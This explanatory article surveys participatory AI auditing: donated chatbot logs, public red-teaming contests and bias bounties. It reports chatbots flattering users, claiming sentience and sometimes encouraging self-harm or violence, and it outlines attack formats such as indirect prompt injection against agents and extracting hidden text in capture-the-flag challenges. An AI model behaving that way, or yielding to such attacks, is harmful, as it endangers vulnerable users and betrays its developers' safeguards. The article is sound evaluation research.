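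The researchers defined 28 behaviours, such as a chatbot claiming to be sentient, and used a language model to search every message for them. On a sample of 560 messages, the model agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time. Accuracy was lower for some sensitive categories. The model flagged 133 messages in which users supposedly expressed violent thoughts, but two researchers who read them all confirmed only 82.

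Chatbots flattered or affirmed the user in more than 70% of their messages and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. When users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, which they did in 69 messages, chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. Moore and colleagues give inconsistent figures for how often chatbots encouraged violent thoughts, with 17% of cases in one passage and a third in another. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Such messages may prolong conversations, or people already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to send them.

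These results describe what happened to 19 people. They can't show how often chatbots contribute to delusions, because the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusional thinking. The researchers also had no comparison group of unharmed users, so it is unclear how much of the flattery is specific to these cases.

Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, the model from the sycophancy episode. *DelusionEval* (2026) tests newer chatbots on 677 conversation histories built from the transcripts of 18 people who reported delusional spirals, and compares their behaviour with the original chatbot's replies. The newer models still showed behaviours associated with these spirals. Donated logs thus supply problematic histories that testers with fake accounts struggle to invent. One weakness is that the transcripts also contain the old chatbot's replies, which may lead a new model to continue in the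 same style.

Other researchers have paid people for their chat histories without looking for those who had been harmed. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) draws on 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, recruited through the crowdwork platform Clickworker. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) collected histories that 300 people had obtained using their rights under the GDPR. The donated histories contained longer conversations over longer periods than WildChat, a collection of conversations from more than 2.6 million users, which makes them better for studying how a person's use changes.

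### How self-selection distorts a rate

People who have had a bad experience often have more reason to donate. Suppose 200 of a chatbot's 10,000 users (2%) have had a seriously harmful conversation. If 10% of those 200 donate their logs but only 2% of the other 9,800 do, the organisers receive 20 logs with a harmful conversation and 196 without. The rate among donors is 20 out of 216, or 9.3%.

In general, if p is the true rate and people with a bad experience are k times as likely to donate, then:

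observed rate = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

More donors would not make the estimate more accurate. With a million users, the organisers would receive 21,600 logs, of which 2,000 would contain a harmful conversation. The rate would still be 9.3%, but the smaller margin of error would make it look more trustworthy.

Organisers could calculate the true rate if they knew k, but they rarely know it. They can at least check how much their result depends on k. The table shows this for the 9.3% in the example and for the 41% of Shipt workers who lost pay.

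| How much likelier affected people are to donate | True rate if 9.3% of donors are affected | True rate if 41% of donors are affected |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 9.3% | 41% |
| 2 times | 4.9% | 26% |
| 5 times | 2.0% | 12% |
| 10 times | 1.0% | 6.5% |

Even in the last row, the Shipt workers whose receipts showed a loss did lose pay. Only the estimate of how many other workers lost pay changes.

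Differences between people who donate data and people who don't can also hide harm. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) studied users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and compared 237 who donated their conversations with participants who did not. Donors tended to have lower well-being and to have used chatbots for longer, but the most intensive users were less likely to donate. An audit of the donated logs alone might therefore overrepresent unhappy users and miss some of the most intensive ones.

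### Remedies and their limits

Random assignment among volunteers, as in Mozilla's second study, makes the groups comparable even if the volunteers are unusual. People annoyed by YouTube may have been more likely to install the extension, but they were equally likely to end up in each group. A difference between the groups is therefore good evidence that the button affected these volunteers. It doesn't show how common bad recommendations are among all users, or whether the button works as well for them. Organisers also can't randomise what they don't control, such as people's credit scores, and it would be unethical to assign people to a chatbot expected to encourage delusions.

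Recruiting a panel reduces selection bias because people are invited whether or not they have a complaint, but they still have to agree to share their records. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), only 767 of 2,884 participants from the research platform Prolific completed the original study and donated their ChatGPT history. After a follow-up, 425 histories remained, from about 15% of the initial participants. The study also required regular ChatGPT use and experience on Prolific, so even the full panel would not have represented the public.

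Weighting corrects for having too many donors of one kind, but not for harmed people being more likely to donate. If people under 30 are a fifth of users but half of donors, analysts can count each younger donor as 0.4 of a person and each older donor as 1.6. But if 2% of users in each age group have been harmed, and harmed users are five times as likely to donate as other users, then about 9.3% of donors in each group will have been harmed, and any weighted average of the two groups will also be 9.3%.

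*The Rise of AI Companions* used a more elaborate correction, the Heckman selection model, which first estimates how likely each person is to donate, then uses that estimate to adjust the results for donors. The researchers could do this because they had survey answers from people who kept their logs private. Most campaigns have no data on the people who didn't donate. Even with such data, the correction depends on assumptions about unmeasured reasons for donating, and researchers can't fully check those assumptions against the data.

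### Privacy and legal access

The records that make an audit informative can also expose the donor. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) reports that, for the Clickworker collection, a program removed names, email addresses and other direct identifiers in the donor's browser before upload. The researchers do not publish the conversations, and they paraphrase the examples in their paper, leaving out exact ages, places and drug names. Someone who mentions a rare illness, an unusual job and a small town may still be easy to identify after their name is deleted. The risk grows when researchers combine several sources. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) includes data from 212 people in India who donated their Google searches and YouTube histories as well as their ChatGPT logs.

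Protecting donors' identities can make it harder for them to withdraw their data. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) kept no link between donors and their histories, and its consent form warned that the researchers could not delete a history on request. Keeping a coded link allows withdrawal but also makes further uses possible. *AI-Assisted Submissions* invited earlier ChatGPT donors to upload their Prolific records without telling them that they were invited because of their previous donation. The new consent form mentioned a possible connection to "prior research records" but did not name the ChatGPT histories. An ethics board approved the protocol and participants consented, but some may not have realised which records the researchers would combine.

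Donors can't consent for the other people in their records. Someone who asks a chatbot how to support a sister through a divorce may reveal the sister's health, finances and address. Removing her name before upload helps, but relatives might still recognise the story. One user in Moore and colleagues' study died by suicide while messaging a chatbot, so someone else must have decided to share at least part of that log. The researchers worked from logs without identifying details and will not release them in full. This protects the people involved but prevents outsiders from fully checking the analysis.

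Companies can also cite the privacy of third parties when they withhold data. In a 2021 court case over workers' access to their own records, Uber argued that concerns about end users' privacy might prevent drivers from receiving their full GPS histories. Calacci and Pentland point out that drivers could collect the same GPS data themselves. They also warn that a company's records cover only what management chose to collect, which may leave out what workers most want to know.

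Collecting data independently carries legal risks. Platforms' terms of service may prohibit automated collection, and Mozilla found it unclear how far American computer-misuse law and the GDPR's research exceptions protect such work. In 2021, Mozilla asked lawmakers to shield public-interest researchers from legal threats and to stop platforms from blocking research tools.

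## Public red-teaming events and contests

Red-teaming events carry less legal risk than independent data collection, because developers have usually agreed to let people attack their models. An organiser gives participants access to one or more models, for an hour or for several weeks, and rewards them for making the models fail.

### How an event works

The organiser writes a set of challenges, each describing a failure that players try to make a model produce, such as a false statement about the law. Players have a time limit and often don't know which company's model they are using, so their opinions of the company can't influence what they try. When a player thinks an attempt has worked, they submit the conversation to a judge. Accepted submissions earn points, and the highest scorers may win a prize.

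A program can judge entries if success produces an exact result it can check. For example, organisers can hide a code word in an application and check whether players submit it, a format security specialists call capture the flag. Challenges about bias or bad advice usually need human judges, who may disagree.

### The 2023 DEF CON event

The Generative Red Team Challenge took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. The convention's AI Village organised it with two non-profits, Humane Intelligence and SeedAI. According to TechRepublic's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*, 2,244 people each took a 50-minute slot with a randomly chosen language model. The models came from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI.

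Players chose from 21 challenges on a board like the one in the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Getting a model to produce political misinformation was worth 20 points, and getting it to show bias against a group of people was worth 50, according to Connecticut Public (2023). *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that seven judges scored the submissions.

The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report 17,469 conversations and 6,384 submissions, of which 2,702 were accepted. That is an acceptance rate of 42.3%, but the slides give 45.39%. The table takes conversation counts from the slides and acceptance rates from ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found*.

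| Challenge | Conversations | Submissions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic | 1,668 | 76% |
| Invented places | 1,069 | 61% |
| Revealing a hidden credit card number | 2,350 | More than half |
| False statements about US law | 435 | 45% |
| Treating a majority and a minority group inconsistently | 191 | 40% |
| Calling one group less valuable than another | 773 | 24% |
| Excusing human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

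These rates are shares of submissions, not of attempts. Players submitted only the conversations they thought had succeeded, so the rates depend partly on how well players could recognise success. A wrong sum is easy to check, but a player and a judge may disagree about whether an answer excuses forced labour. Only about 15% of all conversations led to an accepted submission.

The organisers released their first participation figures later that month, in Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, and their transparency report on 3 April 2024. The report's main finding was that the chatbots resisted most well-known tricks but readily made factual mistakes, often accepting a false assumption in a question and elaborating on it. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence, who co-wrote the report, concluded that companies should worry less about elaborate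 attacks and more about chatbots confirming users' false beliefs. The executive summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), adds that people who share their opinions with a chatbot may unintentionally steer it towards agreement.

Humane Intelligence also published a dataset of the conversations, but did not identify which company's model had produced each one. Comparing the models would have been unfair anyway, because some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied complete systems with extra filters. The report's independence is open to question because its authors included employees of Cohere and Google, whose models were tested, and the participating companies could review it before publication. The authors say they conducted the analysis independently.

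### Singapore's regional challenge

Several of the DEF CON challenges concerned American law and politics. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Humane Intelligence held an event to test AI models for cultural stereotypes found in nine Asian countries. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025), 54 participants, mostly specialists in language, society and culture rather than AI, first met online to discuss which biases mattered in their countries. Indian participants asked to test for bias about caste. Vietnamese participants explained that age bias in their country tends to work against younger people, because older people get more respect.

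In November, the participants spent half a day in Singapore testing four code-named models, with three assigned to each country. IMDA told them to write as ordinary users would, not as attackers. They flagged 2,209 responses as biased, and trained annotators accepted 1,335. An online round in December drew 308 people from seven countries, and annotators accepted 1,887 of their 3,104 submissions. The acceptance rate was about 60% in both rounds.

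In the November round, annotators accepted 67.2% of the submissions in regional languages, compared with 49.2% of those in English. IMDA takes this as a sign that the models' safeguards work less well in other languages, while acknowledging that participants' language skills affected the result. The annotators may also have applied different standards, since staff affiliated with IMDA scored the English submissions and each country had its own annotator for the regional language.

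IMDA also reports that 86.1% of the successful attempts needed only one prompt. This supports its claim that biased answers are easy to produce, but the scoring encouraged single-prompt attempts. A success earned three points if it took one prompt, two points if it took two prompts and one point if it took three.

Annotation was the hardest part of the project. Annotators at the in-person event said they had too little time, and they struggled to label borderline answers as "harmful" or "not harmful". For example, a model that says one profession earns more than another may be repeating a stereotype or stating a fact. IMDA recommends clearer guidance on such cases. Having several annotators review the answers in regional languages would also have helped.

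A second challenge in January 2026 avoided the problem by using a capture-the-flag format. According to IMDA's *Challenge Report* (2026), more than 80 invited participants from 14 countries had three hours to extract hidden text from simulated applications. They were given seven tasks in English and the same seven in a regional language. Success rates were higher in the regional languages for three of the four broad types of attack. These rates are more informative than those from 2024 because IMDA divided successes by all attempts, not only those players chose to submit. However, this format can test only whether an application leaks information, and the first challenge's questions about stereotypes still need human judges.

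### The Adversarial Nibbler challenge

Adversarial Nibbler was an online contest to find harmless-looking prompts that make image generators produce violent, sexual, hateful or stereotyped pictures. Such failures matter because someone could see a disturbing picture without asking for one. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues, 2024) describes the first round, which ran from July to October 2023. A participant typed a prompt and saw up to 12 pictures from five models, in random order and without the models' names. The participant then chose a harmful picture and explained how the prompt had worked, what was wrong with the picture and which group of people it targeted. They also rewrote the prompt to describe the harm openly.

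The platform saved every attempt, even if the participant submitted nothing. The round produced more than 10,000 prompt-picture pairs with automatic safety labels, and about 1,500 of these also have detailed human annotations. Five professional raters checked each submission. To check the raters, the organisers mixed in examples for which they already had an expected answer. Raters gave that answer 92% of the time for pictures and 82% for prompts, which are harder to judge when the wording is deliberately innocent.

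The contest sought diverse participants, but it probably reached a narrow group. The organisers promoted it mainly to academics and held events at American universities. They estimate from website traffic that 57.5% of participants were in North America and almost none were in Africa. Quaye and colleagues acknowledge that the raters were probably even less diverse than the participants, so the raters may have rejected some harms they did not recognise.

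### The public round of NIST's ARIA programme

In September and October 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened part of its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme to the public. Any US resident aged 18 or over could join the online red-teaming round. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), a paper co-written by organisers of the event, reports that 457 people enrolled.

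Players tried to make one application reveal the endings of television series, another recommend meals that broke a user's dietary rules, and a third give false travel information. These tasks stood in for more serious failures. A spoiler, for example, represented private or dangerous information that a model should withhold. Using harmless substitutes protects players from disturbing material, but a model that reveals spoilers may still withhold dangerous information well, since its developer has more reason to prevent those leaks.

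The wider pilot tested seven applications from five organisations (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*). It combined red teaming with a fixed set of questions and ordinary use by other volunteers. Example results in the full report (NIST, 2025) show why it helps to have all three. One meal planner had a risk score, based on annotators' labels, of 6.3 out of 10 on the fixed questions, 3.7 in red teaming and 3.6 in ordinary use. A travel application scored 0.7, 3.5 and 3.1. The fixed questions alone would have made the travel application look almost free of problems, and red teaming alone would have understated the meal planner's problems.

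Annotators made 964 risk judgements in the pilot. They found a broken safeguard in 185 and could not tell in another 111. These totals cover all three kinds of test, so they don't show how often the public succeeded. Kennedy and colleagues give no success counts either. In September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning similar evaluations.

### Prize arenas

An arena is a permanent website that runs one contest after another, whereas DEF CON lasted two and a half days. Gray Swan, a security company that tests models for AI developers, opened its Arena in September 2024 and relaunched it on 20 October 2026. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the relaunch began with a contest offering $300,000 in prizes, paid for by Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. New tasks were scheduled each week until 2 November.

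The contest focuses on agents, AI systems that take actions such as browsing the web for a user. Players attempt indirect prompt injection, hiding instructions in material the agent will read during its task. They work in simulated environments so that a hijacked agent can't do real damage. A person must supervise each agent, and Gray Swan bans players who ignore an agent that misbehaves.

Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, told Kahn that contestants in the first competition could usually break even the best-protected chatbots within about a day. Models have since become more robust, and attacking an agent takes more technical skill. He said fewer people are now able and willing to do it. The Arena's online community has stayed at about 15,000 members, but Fredrikson believes it would be shrinking if Gray Swan had not worked to keep people engaged. The new site has beginners'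 challenges and training certificates to attract newcomers.

### Who plays, and who finds the most

The DEF CON results came from many people. The three winners had 58 accepted submissions between them, about 2% of the total. Their acceptance rate of 81% was much higher than other players', but a 50-minute slot limits how much one person can contribute. The gap in skill is clearer when the tasks are hard. Everyone in Singapore's 2026 challenge solved at least one task in each language, but only six people solved every task. Of the 214 people who tried Adversarial Nibbler, only 88 made a submission.

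An arena that is open for weeks lets skilled regulars do far more than everyone else. Kahn doesn't say what share of successful attacks comes from Gray Swan's best players, so the community of 15,000 could depend on a few dozen people.

Whether an event counts as non-expert participation depends on who takes part. The best player on the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne, which shows how skilled a non-expert can become. The 2024 Singapore participants were experts, but mainly in subjects other than AI. DEF CON attracts security professionals. SeedAI also brought 220 students from 18 states, but the published totals don't separate professionals from other players. The ARIA round was open to everyone, but its organizers specifically invited AI researchers, security specialists, lawyers and ethicists. Its 30 highest scorers later tested office software at a security conference. An open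 event can therefore become a way of recruiting specialists, and its later results are then weak evidence of what the public can find.

### Why a count of successes does not measure safety

Suppose two events test the same two models. Attempts to get a false answer succeed 60% of the time on Model A and 40% of the time on Model B. Attempts to make the model leak private data succeed 5% of the time on Model A and 20% of the time on Model B. The first event awards one point for any success, so players mostly try for false answers, which are easier to get. The second awards 20 points for a leak, so players mostly try for leaks. In each event, players make a total of 1,000 attempts on each model.

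| Event | Attempts at false answers | Attempts at leaks | Successes against A | Successes against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 900 | 100 | 540 + 5 = 545 | 360 + 20 = 380 |
| Second | 100 | 900 | 60 + 45 = 105 | 40 + 180 = 220 |

Model A looks worse in the first event and Model B in the second, although neither model has changed. Dividing by the number of attempts doesn't help, because both models faced the same number. The organisers would have to report each kind of failure separately and then decide how much a leak matters compared with a false answer.

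Separate rates can still mislead if players copy each other. If one player finds a weakness in Model A and 50 others repeat the attack, the organisers will count 51 successes from one flaw. The 2024 Singapore challenge discouraged repetition by awarding extra points for original attempts, and the 2026 challenge banned collaboration and gave each player a different code to find.

Results also depend on luck. In the 2026 challenge, the same prompt sometimes extracted the hidden text and sometimes didn't, so a single success is weak evidence of how often the model fails. A low count of failures doesn't prove that a model is safe either, since the players may have been unskilled, short of time or more interested in another challenge. At DEF CON, for example, the challenge involving a hidden credit card number drew 12 times as many conversations as the one on inconsistent treatment of minority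 groups.

Organisers can collect better evidence by recording failed attempts, as Adversarial Nibbler did. NIST's questionnaire asked red teamers how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and how much effort the attacks took. Automated red teaming can also send identical attempts to every model. Organisers can also ask for flaws that a model's published description does not mention, as they did in the 2024 DEF CON contest (CSET, *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*). Players then have to show that the description is wrong or incomplete, which is more useful than an isolated success to someone deciding whether to use the model.

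### The charge of security theatre

Security theatre means measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argue in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* that red teaming can become security theatre when its purpose and methods are vague and nobody has decided what should be done with the results. A company could then advertise that thousands of hackers had attacked its model, but not say what they found or whether it fixed anything.

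The DEF CON event is open to this criticism because the published conversations don't identify the companies, so outsiders can't use them to check whether a particular company corrected its model. Tech Policy Press' *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI Safety* makes a similar complaint about a later contest, asking OpenAI to be more open about how it acts on findings.

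Organisers accept part of the criticism. Kennedy and colleagues cite Feffer's paper and agree that red teaming isn't a complete solution. *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024) reports that Humane Intelligence's researchers also say public events can't replace other measures, and it notes that the DEF CON event tested only text. But organisers also argue that public events have benefits that private testing lacks.

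One purpose of public red-teaming events is education. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) presents public participation as a way to make people more aware of how generative AI can fail and to prioritise communities' concerns. Greater awareness is a plausible result, and it would be a benefit even if a company ignored every submission. But counts of participants and messages don't show what anyone learned. A short test before and after the event would be better evidence.

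Organisers also say the public brings more varied perspectives than a company's own team. The Singapore workshops are good evidence for this, because participants added caste to a list of biases based on an American test. But varied participants are not enough if the organiser has already decided what counts as a failure. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who create or use red-teaming datasets, and found that the practitioners' ideas of risk led them to overlook the context of use and who the user was. Citing earlier research, they also warn that projects often consult affected people without giving them any say in decisions. The Singapore participants had some influence because they helped define the categories before testing began.

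The third reply is that public events leave data that others can use. Adversarial Nibbler released its annotated prompts, and IMDA plans to turn its results into a standard test for cultural bias. These are the best answers to the charge of theatre, because a later model can take the same test and anyone can see whether it does better.

### Disturbing material, pay and consent

Red-teamers who succeed may have to look at the harmful output they prompted. In Adversarial Nibbler, this could be a realistic picture of an injury or a hateful image of the participant's own ethnic group. Quaye and colleagues encouraged participants to decide which harms they were willing to investigate, and gave them sources of support and a way to contact the team. Participants in contests on the same platform are normally asked to check each other's entries, but the organisers considered it unethical to require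 this for such material. They instead used 14 professional raters who had training in safety work, access to tailored support and pay in line with local norms.

Participants competed for places on a public leaderboard and a chance to publish their findings. At DEF CON, each of the three winners received a graphics card worth $4,500. The cards' total value was about $6 for each of the 2,244 players. This may be fair for an hour's entertainment, but it is harder to defend when people spend weeks doing work that a company would otherwise pay for. Prizes also encourage people to continue after the material starts to upset them, because stopping means losing any chance of being paid. Paying people a fixed amount for their time and letting them skip a category without penalty would reduce that pressure.

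Consent should cover what participants may see and what will happen to their words. NIST's *ARIA Program Companion Document* commits the programme to standard protections for human research subjects, with approval before anyone enrols. Participants in other events may not expect organisers to keep or publish their conversations, including failed attempts. Some contests also restrict how participants may use what they find. Gray Swan's private arenas, which sometimes offer models without their usual safeguards, require players to sign non-disclosure agreements, so a player who finds a serious flaw may not be free to warn the public.

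## Bias bounties and safety bug bounties

Software companies have long paid outsiders to report security flaws, an arrangement called a bug bounty. A bias bounty pays for evidence that a model serves some group of people badly, and a safety bug bounty pays for reports of harmful behaviour that is not an ordinary security flaw. In *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*, Kucenko, Dennler and He (2025) trace the idea of paying for bias reports to two articles from 2018. They searched for bias bounty programmes in November 2024 and found only five, all American.

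### Twitter's image-cropping bounty

Twitter ran the first bias bounty in 2021, after its own tests had partly confirmed users' complaints about its image cropping. Twitter (2021) gave entrants the saliency model and the cropping code, and asked them to find harms that the company's study had missed. Anyone with an account on HackerOne, a platform for security bounties, could enter from 30 July to 6 August. Entrants had to submit a written explanation of the harm and why it mattered, the code and images needed to reproduce it, and an estimate of their entry's score.

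Four judges scored the entries. They first gave each entry points for the type of harm. Harms that arose from natural pictures earned more than those that required doctored ones, and denigration, stereotyping and underrepresentation earned more than damage to someone's reputation, mental health or income. The judges then multiplied the points according to how severe the harm was, how many users it affected, how likely it was to occur (or, for doctored pictures, how easily someone could cause it) and how well the entrant had demonstrated it.

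The winners shared $7,000. The table combines the prizes listed by Kucenko and colleagues with the findings in Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge*.

| Prize | Sum | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| First | $3,500 | The model preferred slimmer, younger, more feminine and lighter-skinned faces |
| Second | $1,000 | It rarely chose people with white hair in group pictures |
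| Third | $500 | It favoured English over Arabic script in memes |
| Most innovative | $1,000 | It preferred emojis with lighter skin |
| Most generalisable | $1,000 | A simple change to a picture could prevent the crop |

The first-place entrant compared pictures with versions in which a chosen feature had been changed, much as the user who swapped the politicians' ties had done. Outsiders also widened the search for bias beyond race and gender, which Twitter's published tests had covered. The winning entries added age and written language, and other entrants looked at veterans and religious groups.

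It is unclear how much non-experts contributed to Twitter's bounty for finding bias in its image-cropping algorithm. Twitter says some successful entrants had no expertise in machine learning. But the winners were a doctoral student in computer science, a company called HALT AI, an electrical engineer who researches technology and human rights, a machine-learning engineer and an anonymous entrant. The requirement to submit working code probably discouraged many people who had noticed a bad crop. The Algorithmic Justice League, a non-profit that studies harm from AI, criticised the bounty for paying nothing to the users who had raised the original complaint.

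Kucenko and colleagues summarise the League's other objections. Giving more points for harms that affect more users discourages people from looking for harms to small groups, such as trans people. Twitter didn't publish the winners' scores, so outsiders couldn't see how the judges had applied the rubric. The risk to Twitter was low, because it had already published the algorithm's flaws and partly withdrawn the algorithm.

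AlgorithmWatch's *Twitter’s algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward* praises the experiment but calls the prizes small and the cropping algorithm less important than the ones that choose posts and advertisements. About 25 entrants received nothing, which implies about 30 in all. Communications of the ACM reports roughly 100 identifications of bias, which could also be right if many entries described several harms.

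Twitter said it would use the rubric in its internal risk assessments, but it held no further public bias bounties. When Kucenko and colleagues did their search, Twitter was still the only company to have run one on its own AI system.

### Later bias bounties

The US Department of Defense opened a bias bounty on 29 January 2024. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024), it was the first of two planned exercises and focused on open-source chatbots. Participants typed messages to a language model and looked for answers that discriminated against legally protected groups in situations relevant to the department. Participants had to be in the United States but, according to the department, needed no coding experience.

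The prizes were $9,000, $5,000 and $2,000, with $250 for anyone who passed a qualifying stage. The winner, Keith Hoodlet, showed that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men, often answering "yes, sir!" A soldier with no technical training could have made these findings, but Hoodlet is a security professional. Kucenko and colleagues found no information about the second bounty. Humane Intelligence later ran a red-teaming exercise for the department on language models in military medicine, according to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*.

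Humane Intelligence has also held its own bias bounties. The first, in May 2024, used data from the DEF CON event and had three levels. Beginners looked for gaps in the dataset and wrote prompts that produced harmful answers. The prize at this level was $800 in each of three categories. Intermediate entrants generated artificial data to fill the gaps, and advanced entrants built a model to predict which prompts would succeed. A later contest on tree planting in India offered prizes for a position paper, and its winners included people with backgrounds in ecology and sustainable development.

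But the contests also moved from reporting bias to building models. A contest on extremist images asked entrants to build a classifier, and had no beginner level because of its subject. In 2022, Bias Buccaneers, a non-profit started by the organisers of Twitter's bounty, asked entrants to build a model that labelled faces by skin tone, perceived gender and age. Such entries are easier to score than a written argument about harm, since a program can compare a model's answers with the correct ones, but they are much harder for a non-expert to produce. Kucenko and colleagues found that winners across the programmes mostly had quantitative backgrounds, often related to AI.

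### An algorithm that checks entries and uses them

Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth (2022), in *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties*, designed a bounty that needs no judges. It applies to models that predict something with a known correct answer, such as whether a person has a job. An entrant submits a rule g that picks out a group, such as "people over 62", and a model h that the entrant claims makes fewer mistakes on that group than the current model f.

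A program tests the claim on held-out data, meaning examples that the entrants have never seen. If h is sufficiently better on the group, the program accepts the entry and produces an updated model:

f′(x) = h(x) if x is in the group, and f(x) otherwise

The new model makes the predictions for that group, and everyone else gets the same prediction as before. The next entrant has to improve on f′.

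To see how much this helps, let μ be the group's share of the population, e_f and e_h the error rates of the old and new models on the group, and r the old model's error rate on everyone else. The overall error rate is an average weighted by the size of each part:

Before: E = μe_f + (1 − μ)r

After: E′ = μe_h + (1 − μ)r

The last term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

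E − E′ = μ(e_f − e_h)

Overall error therefore falls by the group's share of the population times the drop in the group's error rate. If the group is 5% of the population and its error rate falls from 20% to 12%, overall error falls by 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 percentage points. Among 10,000 people, 500 belong to the group, and the model makes 60 mistakes about them instead of 100.

The process has to end because error can't fall below zero. If every accepted entry lowers overall error by at least ε, then T entries lower it by at least Tε. This can't exceed the starting error E₀, so T is at most E₀/ε. For example, if a model starts with 10% error and each accepted entry must lower it by at least 0.4 percentage points, there can be at most 10/0.4 = 25 accepted entries. The real number would usually be smaller, because some mistakes are unavoidable with the available information. If no model could get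 below 6% error, the limit would be (10 − 6)/0.4 = 10 entries.

This also lets an organiser set a budget. If the reward is $1,000 for every 0.1 percentage points of overall error removed, the organiser will never pay more than $100,000 for a model with 10% error. When entries stop succeeding, either the model is close to the best possible or no participant has been able to show otherwise.

### Overlapping groups and small groups

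A later entry can undo the benefit of an earlier one. Suppose the program first accepts a model for people over 60 and then a model for women. Women over 60 now get the second model, which may be worse for them. So after each update, the program checks every group from earlier entries. If an older version of the whole model was sufficiently better for one of those groups, the program returns that group to the older version. Each repair must also lower overall error by the minimum amount, so repairs count towards the limit of 25.

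The minimum weakens the protection for small groups because the algorithm multiplies each improvement by the group's share of the population. With a threshold of 0.4 points, the error rate for a group that is 1% of the population must fall by 40 points before the program will accept an entry or make a repair. For a group that is 0.3%, even a fall from 100% to zero would not be enough. Twitter's rubric also put small groups at a disadvantage, because it counted affected users. An organiser can lower the threshold, but smaller improvements take more data to confirm.

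In one trial, 83 students in 36 teams improved models that predicted facts about people from US census data. One of the most successful teams had 15 updates accepted.

| Group | Share of people | Fall in the group's error | Fall in overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 52.4% | 11.3 points | 5.9 points |
| Women | 47.6% | 10.6 points | 5.1 points |
| People over 30 working unpaid in a family business | 0.2% | 8.1 points | 0.02 points |
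| Cases chosen by a model trained on the current model's errors | 0.1% | 24 points | 0.02 points |

If rewards were proportional to the fall in overall error, the entry for men would earn about 275 times as much as the last one, although the last one helped each member of its group more. The first two entries produced nearly all of the team's total gain of 11.3 points. Since they helped men and women about equally, the starting model was probably poor for both sexes rather than biased against either. A bounty of this kind pays for any avoidable error, even if it isn't considered bias.

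### How repeated checking wears out the held-out data

A useless entry can pass the test by luck. Suppose the held-out data covers 2,000 people, 100 of them in the group, and the current model is wrong about 20 of the 100. An entrant submits a model that is also wrong 20% of the time, but about different people at random. To pass, it must make at least 8 fewer mistakes on these 100 people, which happens about once in 40 tries. That risk may be acceptable for a single entry. But if someone uses software to submit 100 such entries, there is about a 92% chance that at least one will pass and the program will add it to the model.

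An entrant who sees an exact score after each attempt can also keep every change that raised it, including changes that helped only by chance. The model then gradually overfits, meaning that it fits those 2,000 people rather than the population.

Globus-Harris and colleagues' main defence is to tell entrants only whether the program accepted the entry. Few entries can ever be accepted, so nearly all the answers are "no" and reveal little about the held-out data. They prove that the checks remain reliable if the number of held-out examples n is at least:

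n ≥ 65 ln(2U/δ) / ε³

Here U is the number of entries and δ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. In this version of the test, ε is the smallest improvement that the program must not miss, and every accepted entry is guaranteed to be an improvement of at least ε/2. Because the amount of data needed grows logarithmically with U, going from 1,000 entries to a million at a 5% risk requires only about two-thirds more data.

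The cube of ε increases the amount of data needed far more. To guarantee that each of 1,000 entries is worth at least 0.4 points if accepted, the formula requires more than a billion held-out people. This covers the worst case, and far fewer may be enough in practice, but an organiser who uses fewer loses the guarantee. As a simple precaution, the organiser can measure the final model on a second set of data that was not used to decide which entries to accept.

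*Diversified Ensembling* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) did this in a larger competition, in which 139 students predicted people's incomes. They sent in 6,914 entries, 3,137 of them from one team that automated its search, but only 20 updates succeeded. The combined model did better on the separate data than any single team's model, which shows that the method can combine many people's work, but its squared error was only about 0.01% lower than the best team's.

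### What a lay entrant would need

To enter this bounty, somebody who suspects that a model serves a group badly would need at least labelled training data, a way to express the group as a rule, and enough skill to train a better model. A home carer might notice that a benefits system keeps misjudging people who live with a disabled relative. She could describe the group in a sentence, but she couldn't meet the bounty's other requirements.

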